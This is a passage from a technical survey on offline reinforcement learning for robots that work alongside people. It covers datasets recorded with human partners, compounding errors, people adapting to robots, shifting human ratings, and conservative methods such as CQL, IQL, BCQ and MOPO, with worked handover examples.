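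The results of the multi-agent studies apply only partly to a robot with a human partner. In those studies, every agent learns from the log, so each agent's partner keeps changing during training, whereas a person does not train on the robot's log. If future partners share the habits of the recorded ones, the robot only has to identify their convention and follow it. Barde and colleagues treat this ad-hoc coordination as a separate and easier problem.

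A learned policy may not suit a newcomer whose habits differ from those of the people in the log. If everyone in the log takes parts from the left side of the robot arm, the policy will present them on the left, and a new worker who expects them on the right may reach across the arm's path. If the log includes workers with both habits but does not record who prefers which side, the robot cannot tell which side to use. Training inside a learned model is also harder when one partner is a person. A simulator for software agents can run both agents' policies, but the log can be used to model only the responses of the people in it.

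### Training with people in the recordings

Recording robots with people present should narrow some of these gaps, and HABIT is the most direct test so far. Its 60 tasks divide equally among three human roles. A collaborator works with the robot, for example by lifting objects off a shelf so the robot can dust it. A coworker does a separate job at the same table. A supervisor points to what the robot should handle.

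Song and colleagues fine-tuned two robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. For four of the six test tasks, they also trained each model on recordings by the same operator with nobody else at the table. Each version learned from roughly 200 episodes per task, then worked with a real person for 20 trials. A trial succeeded only if the robot handled the objects correctly, followed the required order or cue, and touched neither the person nor anything the person was holding.

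Training with a person present raised the success of π0.5 on all four tasks that could also be trained without one, though only marginally for serving donuts, where the instruction already named the right donut. Both models improved most on the coworker tasks, where models trained on HABIT usually retreated and those trained without a person collided much more often. In food storage, training with a person present also made the robot ignore the gesture less often. The typical failure on collaborator tasks was starting a step before the person had finished theirs. Those tasks need a partner, so there was no training without a person to compare against, and the effect of human presence in the data could not be measured.

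| Role and task | Success, π0.5 | Response to the person, π0.5 | Response to the person, GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborator: table serving | 95% | 4.6 s after the person finished | 7.6 s |
| Collaborator: shelf cleaning | 45% | 2.5 s after the person finished | 4.4 s |
| Coworker: waste sorting | 65% | retreated in 43 of 43 conflicts | retreated in 89% of 47 |
| Coworker: box packaging | 85% | retreated in 49 of 49 conflicts | retreated in 95% of 63 |
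| Supervisor: donut serving | 95% | 7.1 s after the gesture | 9.9 s |
| Supervisor: food storage | 70% | 3.0 s after the gesture | 6.4 s |

The figures in the table are all for models trained on HABIT, and they are imprecise because there were only 20 trials. A success rate of 65% is compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 82%. Retreating in all 92 conflicts is a good result, but if conflicts are independent, a true collision rate of about 3% could still produce it. The count also leaves out conflicts that came after the first failure in a trial.

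Song and colleagues then tested π0.5 with people who did not appear in its training data. Average success over the six tasks fell from 75.8% to 64.2%, and it fell almost as far, to 65%, when the original person wore new colours. Most of the extra failures were in handling objects, although on supervisor tasks the robot also misread new people's gestures more often. These tests varied people's appearance much more than their habits. Only three people took part, and they followed a fixed protocol that in some tasks set the order in which they picked things up. A newcomer with different habits would be a harder test. When two people sorted waste beside the robot, it avoided 44 of 46 collisions. Both failures happened while the two people were moving at once, which never occurs in the training data.

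Song and colleagues credit the gains to their whole recording procedure, including the instruction to retreat and the varied delays, rather than to human presence alone. A model trained on recordings both with and without people did best whether or not a person was there. In food storage, a model trained only on HABIT waited for a gesture even when nobody was at the table. The benefit of including people was smaller in HARP-Bench, where adding the animated person to the training data raised one imitation method's success rate from 10% to 15%. In a test on a real robot, Zhou, Zong and colleagues found an improvement when the person did part of the job but none when the person interrupted it.

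Both projects tested imitation and showed that recordings with people contain useful behaviour that other recordings lack, and that a model can copy it. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm could train on the same recordings, and the ban on off-camera signals would reduce hidden confounding for it too. But the algorithm would choose actions by their estimated return, so someone would first have to define a reward. A reward that counted only boxes packed per hour would treat every retreat as lost time.

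## How people and robot change each other once the policy runs

A robot at work keeps changing the situations it has to handle, while the log it learned from stays fixed. Suppose the arm from the handover example sets a part down crookedly. The worker leans in to straighten it, and the camera now shows a posture that rarely occurs in the log, so the next handover is more likely to go wrong too. Over several weeks, the worker also notices that parts arrive on time and starts preparing the next job instead of watching the arm, so the recorded reaching times no longer apply.

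The growing chain of errors that starts with the crooked part and the change in the worker's routine can each happen without the other. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, analyse each process with a theorem and then run robots in simulated households where the resident reacts to them.

### How errors lead to more errors

In the first theorem, the robot makes an error at each step with some probability, which starts at ε₀. Every error takes the situation further from the training data and raises that probability by a fixed amount k, until it reaches 1. Errors are independent given the current probability, and nothing ever lowers it. The number of errors before the robot fails at every step is

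S = (1 − ε₀) / k.

With an initial error rate of 0.1 and an increase of 0.05 per error, S is 18. Patel and Chernova prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot has made that many errors by step

t = [(√(L/2) + √(L/2 + 4ε₀S)) / (2ε₀)]², where L = ln(1/δ).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and t comes to about 435 steps.

This bound is very loose because the proof treats the error rate as fixed at 0.1. In the model, the first error takes 10 steps on average, the second takes another 6.7, and the eighteenth takes just over one more. All eighteen take about 51 steps on average.

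The assumption that errors are never repaired matters much more. Suppose that at each step the worker has a 10% chance of repairing any given error, which takes its 0.05 back off the error rate. An error then lasts ten steps on average and causes 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 further errors. Those cause 0.25 more, and so on, so the error rate settles at about

0.1 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.2.

If the chance of repair were below 5%, each error would cause more than one further error before the worker fixed it, and the robot would eventually fail at nearly every step. The worker can therefore prevent total failure, but doing so takes time. Even at an error rate of 0.2, the worker has twice as many errors to fix as expected from the initial rate.

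Patel and Chernova liken this drift to a known problem in imitation learning. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a cloned policy's errors can grow exponentially with task length when actions are continuous, even in smooth and stable physical systems, but at most polynomially when actions are discrete. Choosing which tool to fetch is a discrete action, while steering the arm towards a hand is continuous.

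*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies: predicting several actions at a time and including exploratory actions in the recorded data. Exploratory actions provide data on what happens outside the usual trajectories, but they are harder to justify around people. Offline reinforcement learning could in principle learn to recover from a bad state by combining parts of different recordings, if the log includes someone recovering from a similar state.

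### When people revise their goals

Patel and Chernova illustrate the second process with a busy person who makes scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns every morning. When a robot takes over the toast and hash browns, the person has time to make a vegetable omelette.

Let g₀ stand for the goals in the recorded data and H(π) for the goals that the person forms when the robot follows policy π. V(π, g) is the joint value, meaning what the person gains from the completed goals minus the effort they spend. Offline training picks the policy π_off that maximises V(π, g₀), although the quantity that matters in use is V(π, H(π)). The second theorem compares them:

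max_π V(π, H(π)) ≥ V(π_off, H(π_off)).

The inequality holds automatically because π_off is one of the policies on the left-hand side. The proof assumes that the robot's actions carry no penalty and that the person chooses goals to maximise the same value that the robot is meant to increase. By the theorem, the offline policy is suboptimal when the person adopts goals that another policy would serve better.

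Suppose the robot has time for one more job after the toast and hash browns. Wiping the counter is worth 1. Chopping vegetables is worth 0 in the log, where nobody makes omelettes, but it is worth 4 to a person who has started making them. Under the offline policy, the robot wipes the counter every morning, which is worth 3 less to that person than chopping vegetables.

There is no gap if people keep their recorded goals whatever the robot does. Patel and Chernova add that a gap appears whenever goals change, but goals can change without creating one. If the robot could chop vegetables only by giving up the toast and hash browns, the person would have no time to make an omelette and the vegetables would go to waste. The offline policy would still be the best one available, even though the person had adapted to it.

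Retraining on fresh data can still settle on a poor policy. Researchers study this problem in performative reinforcement learning, where the transition probabilities and rewards depend on the policy in use. The usual method is repeated retraining, which *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as training a new policy after each deployment. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that existing methods of this kind aim for a stable policy, which is the best response to the conditions it creates but may not be the best policy overall.

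Suppose workers are tired after weeks of medium-speed handovers, and the return for medium speed drops from 8 to 5. An occasional slow handover now returns 4 instead of 6, because workers reach too early. In a fresh log, medium speed would still have the higher return, so retraining would keep it. But an arm that had always been slow would still get a return of 6.

### A simulated home with a resident who reacts

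Patel and Chernova simulated three households over several weeks, using routines from a crowdsourced dataset. Their robots learned a resident's routine and moved objects before the resident needed them. The experiment used two kinds of resident. A scripted resident followed the recorded routine, skipped whatever the robot had already done and collected objects from wherever the robot had left them. The other was a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which could accept what the robot did, undo it, or move the object to where it would be needed. Every five days the robots retrained on all the data so far, including their own actions.

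Two earlier systems, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, had predicted actions well in tests on fixed recordings, with F1 scores of 0.634 and 0.677. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missed actions. The table gives closed-loop results for these two systems, Patel and Chernova's GAP method, and two comparisons. Net actions saved is the number of actions the robot spared the resident minus the number the resident took to undo its work, as a percentage of the actions the resident would have taken alone.

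| System | F1, scripted user | F1, language-model user | Net actions saved, scripted | Net actions saved, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.264 | 0.216 | 16.6% | 2.1% |
| STREAK | 0.296 | 0.002 | 20.3% | −159.9% |
| Language model alone | 0.310 | 0.076 | 19.5% | −174.5% |
| GAP | 0.452 | 0.388 | 30.8% | 17.7% |
| Oracle | 0.651 | 0.617 | 51.3% | 44.4% |

With the language-model user, STREAK added about 160 actions for every 100 that the resident would have taken alone, even after the researchers had limited it to two actions per time step to stop it from diverging completely.

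Drift accounts for only part of the drop from the offline scores. Even the oracle, which knows every future move, scores only 0.651 in the closed loop because it acts one step ahead and cannot respond in advance to several moves that happen in the same step. That is about the same as SLaTe-PRO's offline score.

The two earlier systems did worse with the language-model user than with the scripted one, even though the language-model user could undo mistakes. Undoing a mistake puts the object back, but it also adds moves that aren't part of any routine, and the systems then retrained on those moves. Patel and Chernova also note that the language-model user behaves less predictably.

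GAP held up better, which the researchers attribute to two features. It infers the goal behind a series of moves, such as a cereal breakfast, and keeps a graph of the steps towards it. If the robot has already put out the bowl, GAP still predicts that the milk and spoon will be needed. It also learns which placements the resident accepts and how early to make them, and it avoids repeating one that the resident has just rejected. GAP uses GPT-4o-mini to label goals, but the language model alone does not explain the result, because it did badly when predicting moves by itself. GAP was still saving work after weeks of closed-loop use, whereas the first theorem implies that it would fail at every step.

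In another test, closer to offline learning, the robots only observed until the last five days, so their training data contained no robot actions. With the scripted user, SLaTe-PRO saved 24.2% of actions this way, compared with 16.6% when it acted and retrained throughout. GAP also improved, saving 36.1% instead of 30.8%, but STREAK saved only 0.4% instead of 20.3%. Data that include the robot's own behaviour can therefore help or harm, depending on the method.

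Patel and Chernova also tried to keep the robot's mistakes out of its training data by using only the user's actions and the robot actions that the user had accepted. With the scripted user, net actions saved fell by 14.3 percentage points, and the share of the user's actions that the robot disrupted rose by 19.1 points. They suspect that the filtered data resembled actual use less, because the robot still made mistakes but its training data no longer included them. Discarding low-return recordings before behavior cloning might have the same drawback when robots work with people.

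These systems predict a routine and act on the prediction without maximising a reward, so none of them uses offline reinforcement learning. The experiment involved no real people, and both simulated users kept the goals in the recorded routine, though they occasionally acted on a goal early. The experiment is therefore relevant to drift caused by errors and to people's immediate reactions to those errors, but it does not test the second theorem.

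### How real people adapt

Studies show that people change how they respond to a robot they meet repeatedly, sometimes within an hour. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) tested a simulated autonomous car that planned with a fixed model of drivers, which predicted that people would yield if the car pushed in. Each participant met the car 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The 45 online participants chose to pass it more often at the end than at the start, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded even at first. Ten people who used a steering wheel and pedals also slowed down less by the end. They had practised alone until they reached expert scores, so improving skill is an unlikely explanation. The car was rewarded for slowing people down, which gave drivers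 a reason to resist it.

People also adapt to a robot that gives way. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) had 30 people drive through 20 consecutive merges with each of three controllers for the robot car. When the car yielded predictably, drivers pressed ahead more as the merges went on. They also trusted this controller most, with a median rating of 5 out of 7, so the change did not come from distrust. An estimate of how often people let the car in would have been too high if it were based only on a log of the early merges.

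Drivers on public roads treat autonomous cars differently too. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, compared 706 cases of someone cutting in front of a Waymo car with 3,172 in front of human-driven cars nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres for the Waymo car and 9.57 metres for the others, and a difference remained when the researchers matched the cases by speed. But gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo car, at 9.1% compared with 14.4%. Drivers may be exploiting its caution, or they may have judged correctly that it brakes reliably. The data are a snapshot and cannot show whether anyone's behaviour changed, but they suggest that an autonomous car trained on how people treat human drivers would wrongly predict how people treat it.

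People also adapt to robots in cooperative tasks, where the two aren't competing for space. In Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues' *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), six blind people walked through a museum with a guide robot in three weekly sessions. When something blocked the way, they could speak to bystanders themselves or have the robot do it. One participant left this to the robot 20% of the time in the first session and every time after that. Another never did so in the first session, but did 57.1% of the time in the second and 12.5% in the third.

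The participants also learned what the robot's movements meant. One realised that small shifts back and forth meant it was searching for a path, and waited for it to finish. Another acted on 71% of the robot's obstacle alerts in the first week but only 39% in the third. Routes and crowds varied from week to week, so adaptation may not explain all of these changes. Still, a policy trained on data from the first week would have predicted help at moments when, by the third week, people preferred to wait.

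Users changed fastest in *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), a study of a robotic hand that shares control with its user. Average completion time fell from 306 seconds in the first trial to 251 in the second and 235 in the third. A log of first attempts would capture only beginners' behavior, and these users were no longer beginners after a trial or two. *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2025) also reports changes in people's pull force and handedness over repeated handovers from a robot.

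### Ratings that depend on what the robot did before

Rewards in a log can also go out of date if they come from people's judgements. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third, it behaved passably for everyone. The first step of the third round was identical in all groups, but its average rating was 9.8 if the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had behaved passably and −10.8 if it had behaved well. On average, participants rated the step positively only when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour.

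MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such ratings resemble an advantage, the difference between the value of an action and the average value of what the policy currently does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

A worker might rate each handover by comparing it with the arm's usual one. If the arm usually hands over slowly, which is worth 6, a medium-speed handover worth 8 would get a rating of +2. Once the arm always uses medium speed, the same handover would get 0. An algorithm that treats the ratings as rewards would then wrongly assign medium-speed handovers no value. MacGlashan and colleagues note that in longer tasks this mistake can lead an agent to keep repeating a loop of actions that earns praise.

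The COACH algorithm avoids the problem by using each rating directly to make the action more or less likely. This works because the trainer is watching the policy that the algorithm is updating. Ratings in a fixed log refer to the behaviour policy instead. They can show which actions were better than that policy's usual choices, which is enough for a first improvement, but not how people would rate the resulting policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this point to any signal that measures progress relative to the learner's current ability.

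Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, found a similar inconsistency in ratings that 50 people gave to agents learning three video games. Individual raters gave very different scores to similar behaviour, most clearly in the two games that required exploration. Ji and Chen think that raters reward attempts early on and expect results later, though lapses of attention could also explain some of the variation. They therefore compare only ratings given within the same five seconds, when the rater's standard has had little time to change.

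A robot's reward can also come from people's spontaneous reactions, which are even harder to interpret. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 people using it. People reacted visibly to its errors, but also to their phones and to each other. Only seven came back to start another session, too few to measure how reactions change with familiarity. The checkers log can't be used to measure this either, because most of its reward came from players' emotional responses to the robot's random expressions during short sessions. Players who were pleased by a surprise smile might react little once a learned policy made the robot smile after every move.

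## Training policies to stay close to the data

Conservative training, also called pessimism, steers a policy away from actions that are rare or absent in the log. Researchers developed it mainly to prevent overestimation. In the handover example, where the Q-values are 6 for slow, 8 for medium and an extrapolated 10 for fast, a conservative method should make the arm choose medium. The main methods differ in whether they apply pessimism to the choice of action, the Q-values, or a learned model of the environment.

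### Restricting the policy to recorded actions

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) in the same paper that named extrapolation error. BCQ first trains a generative model G on the log. Given a state, G proposes actions like those recorded in similar states. The policy draws n proposals, adjusts each one slightly, and takes the version with the highest Q-value:

π(s) = argmaxᵢ Q(s, aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ)), with a₁, …, aₙ drawn from G(s).

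Another network chooses the adjustment ξ, which cannot exceed a set limit. On the handover log, G would propose slow and medium, and medium would have the higher Q-value. BCQ amounts to behaviour cloning if it uses one proposal and no adjustment, but with very many proposals and a wide limit it becomes ordinary Q-learning and could choose fast again.

In tests on simulated robots, BCQ always matched or beat the behaviour policy, including when the data came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and noisily otherwise. However, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) later found that when a single policy had produced all the data, existing offline methods failed to outperform that policy. BCQ also depends on how well G fits the log. If G generates actions that are not in the log, their Q-values are as unreliable as before.

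TD3+BC needs no generative model. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took an existing online algorithm, TD3, and added a cloning term to the objective for its policy:

π = argmax E[λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²].

The first term favours actions with high Q-values, and the second penalises the squared distance from the recorded action a. Fujimoto and Gu set λ to 2.5 divided by the average size of the Q-values in the log, so that the balance does not depend on the scale of the rewards.

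The handover speeds lie on a scale where slow is −1, medium is 0 and fast is 1. The average Q-value in the log is 7, so λ is about 0.36, and the policy's speed is −0.14, just below medium. The cloning term alone would give −0.5, halfway between the two recorded speeds. An intermediate speed is harmless here, but if operators had steered a mobile robot past a worker on the left half of the time and on the right the other half, the cloning term would pull the policy towards the middle, where the worker is standing.

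TD3+BC matched the best competing algorithm on a standard set of simulated robots in less than half the training time. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it as a de facto standard baseline and improves on it with more recent design choices. But Fujimoto and Gu found that every offline algorithm they tested, including TD3+BC, performed inconsistently. When they ran a trained policy for ten episodes, the worst episode often scored far below the average, whereas policies trained online were consistent. Results also depended on when training stopped. They suspect distribution shift is the cause, and say the instability casts doubt on using offline reinforcement learning where safety is critical.

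### Lowering the values of missing actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the policy free to choose any action but changes the Q-values it chooses by. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual Bellman error:

α · E[log Σ_b exp Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)] + ½ · E[(Q(s, a) − target)²].

Here a is the recorded action, the sum runs over all possible actions b, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm of the sum is close to the highest Q-value in the state, so training pushes down whichever values are highest and pushes up those of recorded actions. For each action, the downward push is

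exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b) − (share of a in the log).

A negative result means that the value goes up. For the handovers, one step works out as follows.

| Speed | Q-value | Exponential share | Share of log | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6 | 0.02 | 0.5 | up 0.48 |
| Medium | 8 | 0.12 | 0.5 | up 0.38 |
| Fast | 10 | 0.87 | 0 | down 0.87 |

With α and the step size both set to 1, the values become 6.48 for slow, 8.38 for medium and 9.13 for fast, so fast is still highest. From the next step on, the Bellman error pulls slow and medium back towards their recorded averages, but fast has no recorded data to counter the fall in its value. After the third step, fast is at 8.00 and medium at 8.26, so the policy switches to medium.

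If α is too large, the penalty outweighs the recorded returns. Suppose that 90% of the logged handovers were slow and 10% medium, still with returns of 6 and 8. Once training has lowered the value of fast enough to rule it out, any α above 0.45 gives slow the highest value, even though medium had the higher return. Liu describes excessive conservatism as behaviour cloning with extra machinery. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that CQL has a related weakness. On two simulated robots, with a log that mixed expert and random actions, CQL did worse as the random share grew.

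Kumar and colleagues tested CQL on human demonstrations for a simulated robotic hand, and it beat behaviour cloning on all four tasks. But on three of them it scored below 10 on a scale where an expert scores about 100. Mandlekar and colleagues later found that cloning did far better than CQL in their can-moving experiments.

### Learning only from recorded actions

The value of a fast handover cannot mislead an algorithm that never asks for it. That is the idea behind implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, built from three training objectives:

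- Fit a state value V(s) by minimising E[w · (Q(s, a) − V(s))²], where the weight w is τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s) and 1 − τ if it is below.
- Move Q(s, a) towards r + γ · V(s′).
- Train the policy by maximising E[exp(β · (Q(s, a) − V(s))) · log π(a | s)].

All three use only actions from the log. With τ at 0.5, V is the average of the recorded Q-values, which is 7 for the handovers. Raising τ gives more weight to the better actions, so V approaches the best recorded value and reaches 7.8 when τ is 0.9. If the arm first has to pick the part up, the target for picking up is then 0.9 × 7.8 = 7.02. The true value is 7.2, and ordinary Q-learning would use 9.

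The policy is trained by a weighted form of behavior cloning. With β at 1, each medium-speed handover counts about 7.4 times as much as a slow one, so the policy chooses medium speed 88% of the time. With β at 3, it chooses medium speed more than 99% of the time.

Favouring high values is risky when results depend on luck. A medium-speed handover returns 9 with a patient worker, and an algorithm that favoured the best individual outcomes might treat 9 as the value of medium speed. Kostrikov and colleagues avoid this by applying τ only to Q-values, which already average over what happened next, but that average covers only the people in the log.

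IQL is also sensitive to its settings. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), setting τ too high lowered the total score by 16.2%, and leaving the rewards unnormalised lowered it by 17.2%.

### Penalising an uncertain model

Model-based methods use the log to train a simulator and then let the policy practise in it. The policy can try unrecorded actions there, but it can also exploit the simulator's mistakes. *MOPO* (2020) subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

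r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where u estimates how wrong the model might be. *MOReL* (2020) instead divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. An unknown pair sends the simulated robot to a state called HALT, from which it cannot leave, with a reward of −κ. As *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, a pair counts as unknown if the predictions of several separately trained models differ by more than a threshold.

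Suppose the models predict a reward of 10 for a fast handover with an uncertainty of 3, and are certain about the reward for a medium-speed one. With λ at 1, the fast handover's penalized reward is 7, which is lower than the medium one's, so the policy chooses medium. With λ at 0.5, it is 8.5, which is higher, so the policy chooses fast and the arm startles the worker. MOReL with a threshold of 2 would rule out the fast handover for any large κ. Like MOReL, *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the simulated run at unknown state-action pairs, but it does not add the large negative reward.

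MOPO's learned policy is guaranteed to do about as well as any policy that stays where u is small, provided u is a true upper limit on the model's error. In practice, MOPO relies on rules of thumb based on a group of neural networks, according to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024). *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the log contains it. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapted the penalty for training physical robots.

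Around people, the simulator must also predict how a person will respond. Models trained on the same log can make similar predictions and all be wrong. If nine in ten workers in the log reach for the part, the models will predict the same behavior at a plant where most workers pull back. MOPO's penalty can also discourage handovers that are well recorded, because its usual u is the largest spread that any of its networks predicts, and people who move unpredictably produce a large spread even when the log covers them well.

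### What the guarantees promise

For CQL, Kumar and colleagues prove that the estimated value of the learned policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value in any recorded state. The proof assumes that the penalty is strong enough to cover sampling error and that the policy changes slowly during training. The limit applies to the policy's average value, not to the value of each action. In the handover example with α at 1, the estimate for slow would end up near 6.48, above its true value of 6.

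Kumar and colleagues also compare the learned policy with the behaviour policy:

J(π) ≥ J(π_β) − ζ,

where J is the expected return and π_β the behaviour policy. The allowance ζ shrinks as the log grows, but slowly: halving its sampling-error term takes about four times as much data. Part of that term also grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ is 0.99. The checkers log has about 13 steps for each of its 18 states, so for a log like that the formula would probably permit a policy much worse than the one that recorded it.

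BCQ has a stronger guarantee in deterministic environments, where a version that stores values in a table will match or beat the behaviour policy from any recorded state. In these environments, one recording of an action in a given state shows its only possible outcome, whereas a person can respond to the same action in different ways. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a policy's estimated value is free of extrapolation error for every reward function only if the transition probabilities in the log equal the real ones for all states and actions the policy can reach.

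With people, that condition can fail no matter how large the log is. All of these guarantees apply only to the process that produced the data. If CQL values medium handovers at 7.5, that is a valid lower bound at the plant where they return 8. At the plant with mostly hurried workers, they return only 3, but the theorem doesn't cover that plant. Kumar and colleagues note that a policy may encounter unfamiliar states in use. The guarantees also concern only expected reward, so a policy can satisfy them and still cause rare accidents that barely change the average, or harm that the reward doesn't measure.

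### Why caution about data can be rough on people

Suppose that operators usually kept pressing a part into the worker's palm for half a second after it had arrived, and let go promptly in only 1% of handovers. Prompt release returns 8 and pressing returns 6. For a single decision, CQL underestimates a policy's value by

α · Σₐ π(a) · (π(a) / π_β(a) − 1).

A policy that always lets go promptly therefore loses 99α, while one that always presses loses about 0.01α. With α at just 0.03, prompt release drops to about 5 and pressing stays at about 6, so the uncomfortable habit scores higher because it is common in the data.

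Other methods preserve the habit to different degrees. If BCQ draws ten proposals, there is only about a 10% chance that at least one is a prompt release. IQL would let go promptly about 7% of the time with β at 1 and 80% of the time with β at 3. If the reward doesn't account for the pressing, no setting of β helps, because the values are no higher for letting go.

If the arm never stopped in the log, MOReL may also classify stopping beside a person as unknown and penalize it as heavily as a violent movement. To keep stopping available, a designer has to record examples of it or handle it outside the learned policy.

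Conservative training also cannot detect when a familiar action has become a bad one, because its caution depends on what the robot did during recording and does not respond to changes in the person. If workers grow tired of medium-speed handovers and start to pull back, those handovers still make up half of the log. G will keep proposing them, CQL will keep supporting their value, and the predictions of models trained on the old data will still agree.

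### Planning for a range of responses

Distributionally robust training deals with changed responses more directly. Instead of relying on one set of transition probabilities, it considers a set U of them and plans for the worst:

target = r + γ · min over P in U of E[V(s′)], with s′ drawn from P.

For the handovers, U could cover plants where 40% to 90% of workers are patient. Medium speed is then worth only 3 in the worst case, so the arm hands over slowly, which is worth 6. This protects the second plant but loses 2 per handover at the first. If the designer had allowed only for 80% to 90%, medium speed would be worth 7 in the worst case, and the arm would use it at both plants.

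The designer cannot use the log to decide how wide the range should be, because it contains nobody from the next plant. If the worst case applies separately at every step, the robot may also plan for a person who always reacts badly at the worst moment, which no real worker does. Kumar and colleagues say that such robust methods tend to be highly conservative, and expect CQL to be less so because it does not lower every value. Robust training also needs an estimate to build the range around, and the log provides no estimate for fast handovers, so the designer would still need pessimism about missing actions.

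### When pessimism produces safe behaviour

Pessimism can make a policy safer even when the rewards it is trained on are wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms. For many of these policies, they replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. On a simulated hopping robot, policies trained on these wrong rewards often did better than both the behaviour policy and a clone of it, and kept the robot upright for longer.

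This happens because the recordings stopped when the hopper fell, so actions that lead to a fall also lead to states with no data. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm avoids such actions whatever the reward. Li and colleagues prove that it approximately solves the problem of maximising the recorded reward while staying within the data's coverage over the long term. They call this tendency a "survival instinct". A behaviour-cloned policy lacks it because it copies actions one at a time, including those that come just before a fall.

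Li and colleagues also derive a safety result. If the log covers only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within it, the learned policy will visit only safe states with high probability. The behaviour policy need not have been safe, because engineers can delete unsafe states from the log afterwards. They tested this by removing every step with a safety cost from a set of benchmark logs and running two unmodified algorithms on the rest. These algorithms performed comparably to the best specialised safety algorithm for each task, and safety costs were generally low except in tasks that involved moving in a circle.

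This is a serious reason to control what goes into a log of human interaction. In the HABIT recordings, for example, the arms retreat when a collision is near. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm trained on them should retreat too, even if the reward counted only boxes packed per hour.

However, many human logs would not meet these conditions. Li and colleagues found that the effect weakened when several different policies had produced the data, because a learned policy could then stay close to the data in many ways, and which one it learned depended on the reward. If some operators retreat, others pause and others push on, pessimism alone will not make the policy retreat. The checkers log, with its random actions, is an extreme case. Variety in the log helps reduce overestimation, but it also makes a correct reward more important.

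The way a log marks the end of a run also affects what an algorithm can learn from it. In the crowd recordings by Zhou and colleagues, a run ends when the robot reaches its goal, hits a pedestrian or runs out of time, and the termination signal is the same in all three cases. An algorithm would need the reward as well as that signal to learn which endings to avoid.

Removing unsafe states from the training data is harder when a robot works with people than in the simulated Hopper task, because whether a hand position is safe can depend on an intention that the sensors don't detect. Even if every unsafe state is removed, the data guarantees safety only if the state transitions stay the same. A new worker's behavior can lead the robot into states the data doesn't cover, even if the robot takes no unusual action.

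Results also depended on the algorithm. ATAC and PSPI, which are provably pessimistic, did best. IQL coped less well with wrong rewards, and CQL failed almost completely on one of the simulated walkers. Li and colleagues also warn that a log can be biased against what its users want, and then even the right reward may not produce the right behaviour. Logs from the operators who kept pressing parts into people's palms would have this bias.

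### From simulated crowds to large robot models

A 2023 crowd-navigation study by Zhou and colleagues was an early application of conservative training to robots among people. Their method, ST2-ORL, combines IQL with a network that tracks how the robot and pedestrians have moved relative to each other over the last three time steps. They trained it on 500,000 recorded steps for each of two simulated settings, one with six pedestrians and one with nine. The table gives the share of test runs that ended in a collision.

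| Method | Six pedestrians | Nine pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance rule used for the log | 6.6% | 7.2% |
| Behaviour cloning | 14.4% | 19.8% |
| IQL | 10.6% | 14.0% |
| ST2-ORL | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| SARL, trained online | 0.6% | 1.6% |

IQL by itself collided more often than the rule that had generated its training data. The large improvement came when Zhou and colleagues added the network that tracks movement, so better information about the pedestrians mattered at least as much as conservative training. The simulated pedestrians could not see the robot and followed the same avoidance rule in the tests as in the log, so the study could not show what happens when people respond to the robot or move differently from those in the log.

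By 2026, researchers were applying similar caution to large pretrained robot models. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model that turns images and instructions into movements to recordings of uneven quality. The method uses no rewards or Q-values, so it is a form of weighted imitation rather than offline reinforcement learning.

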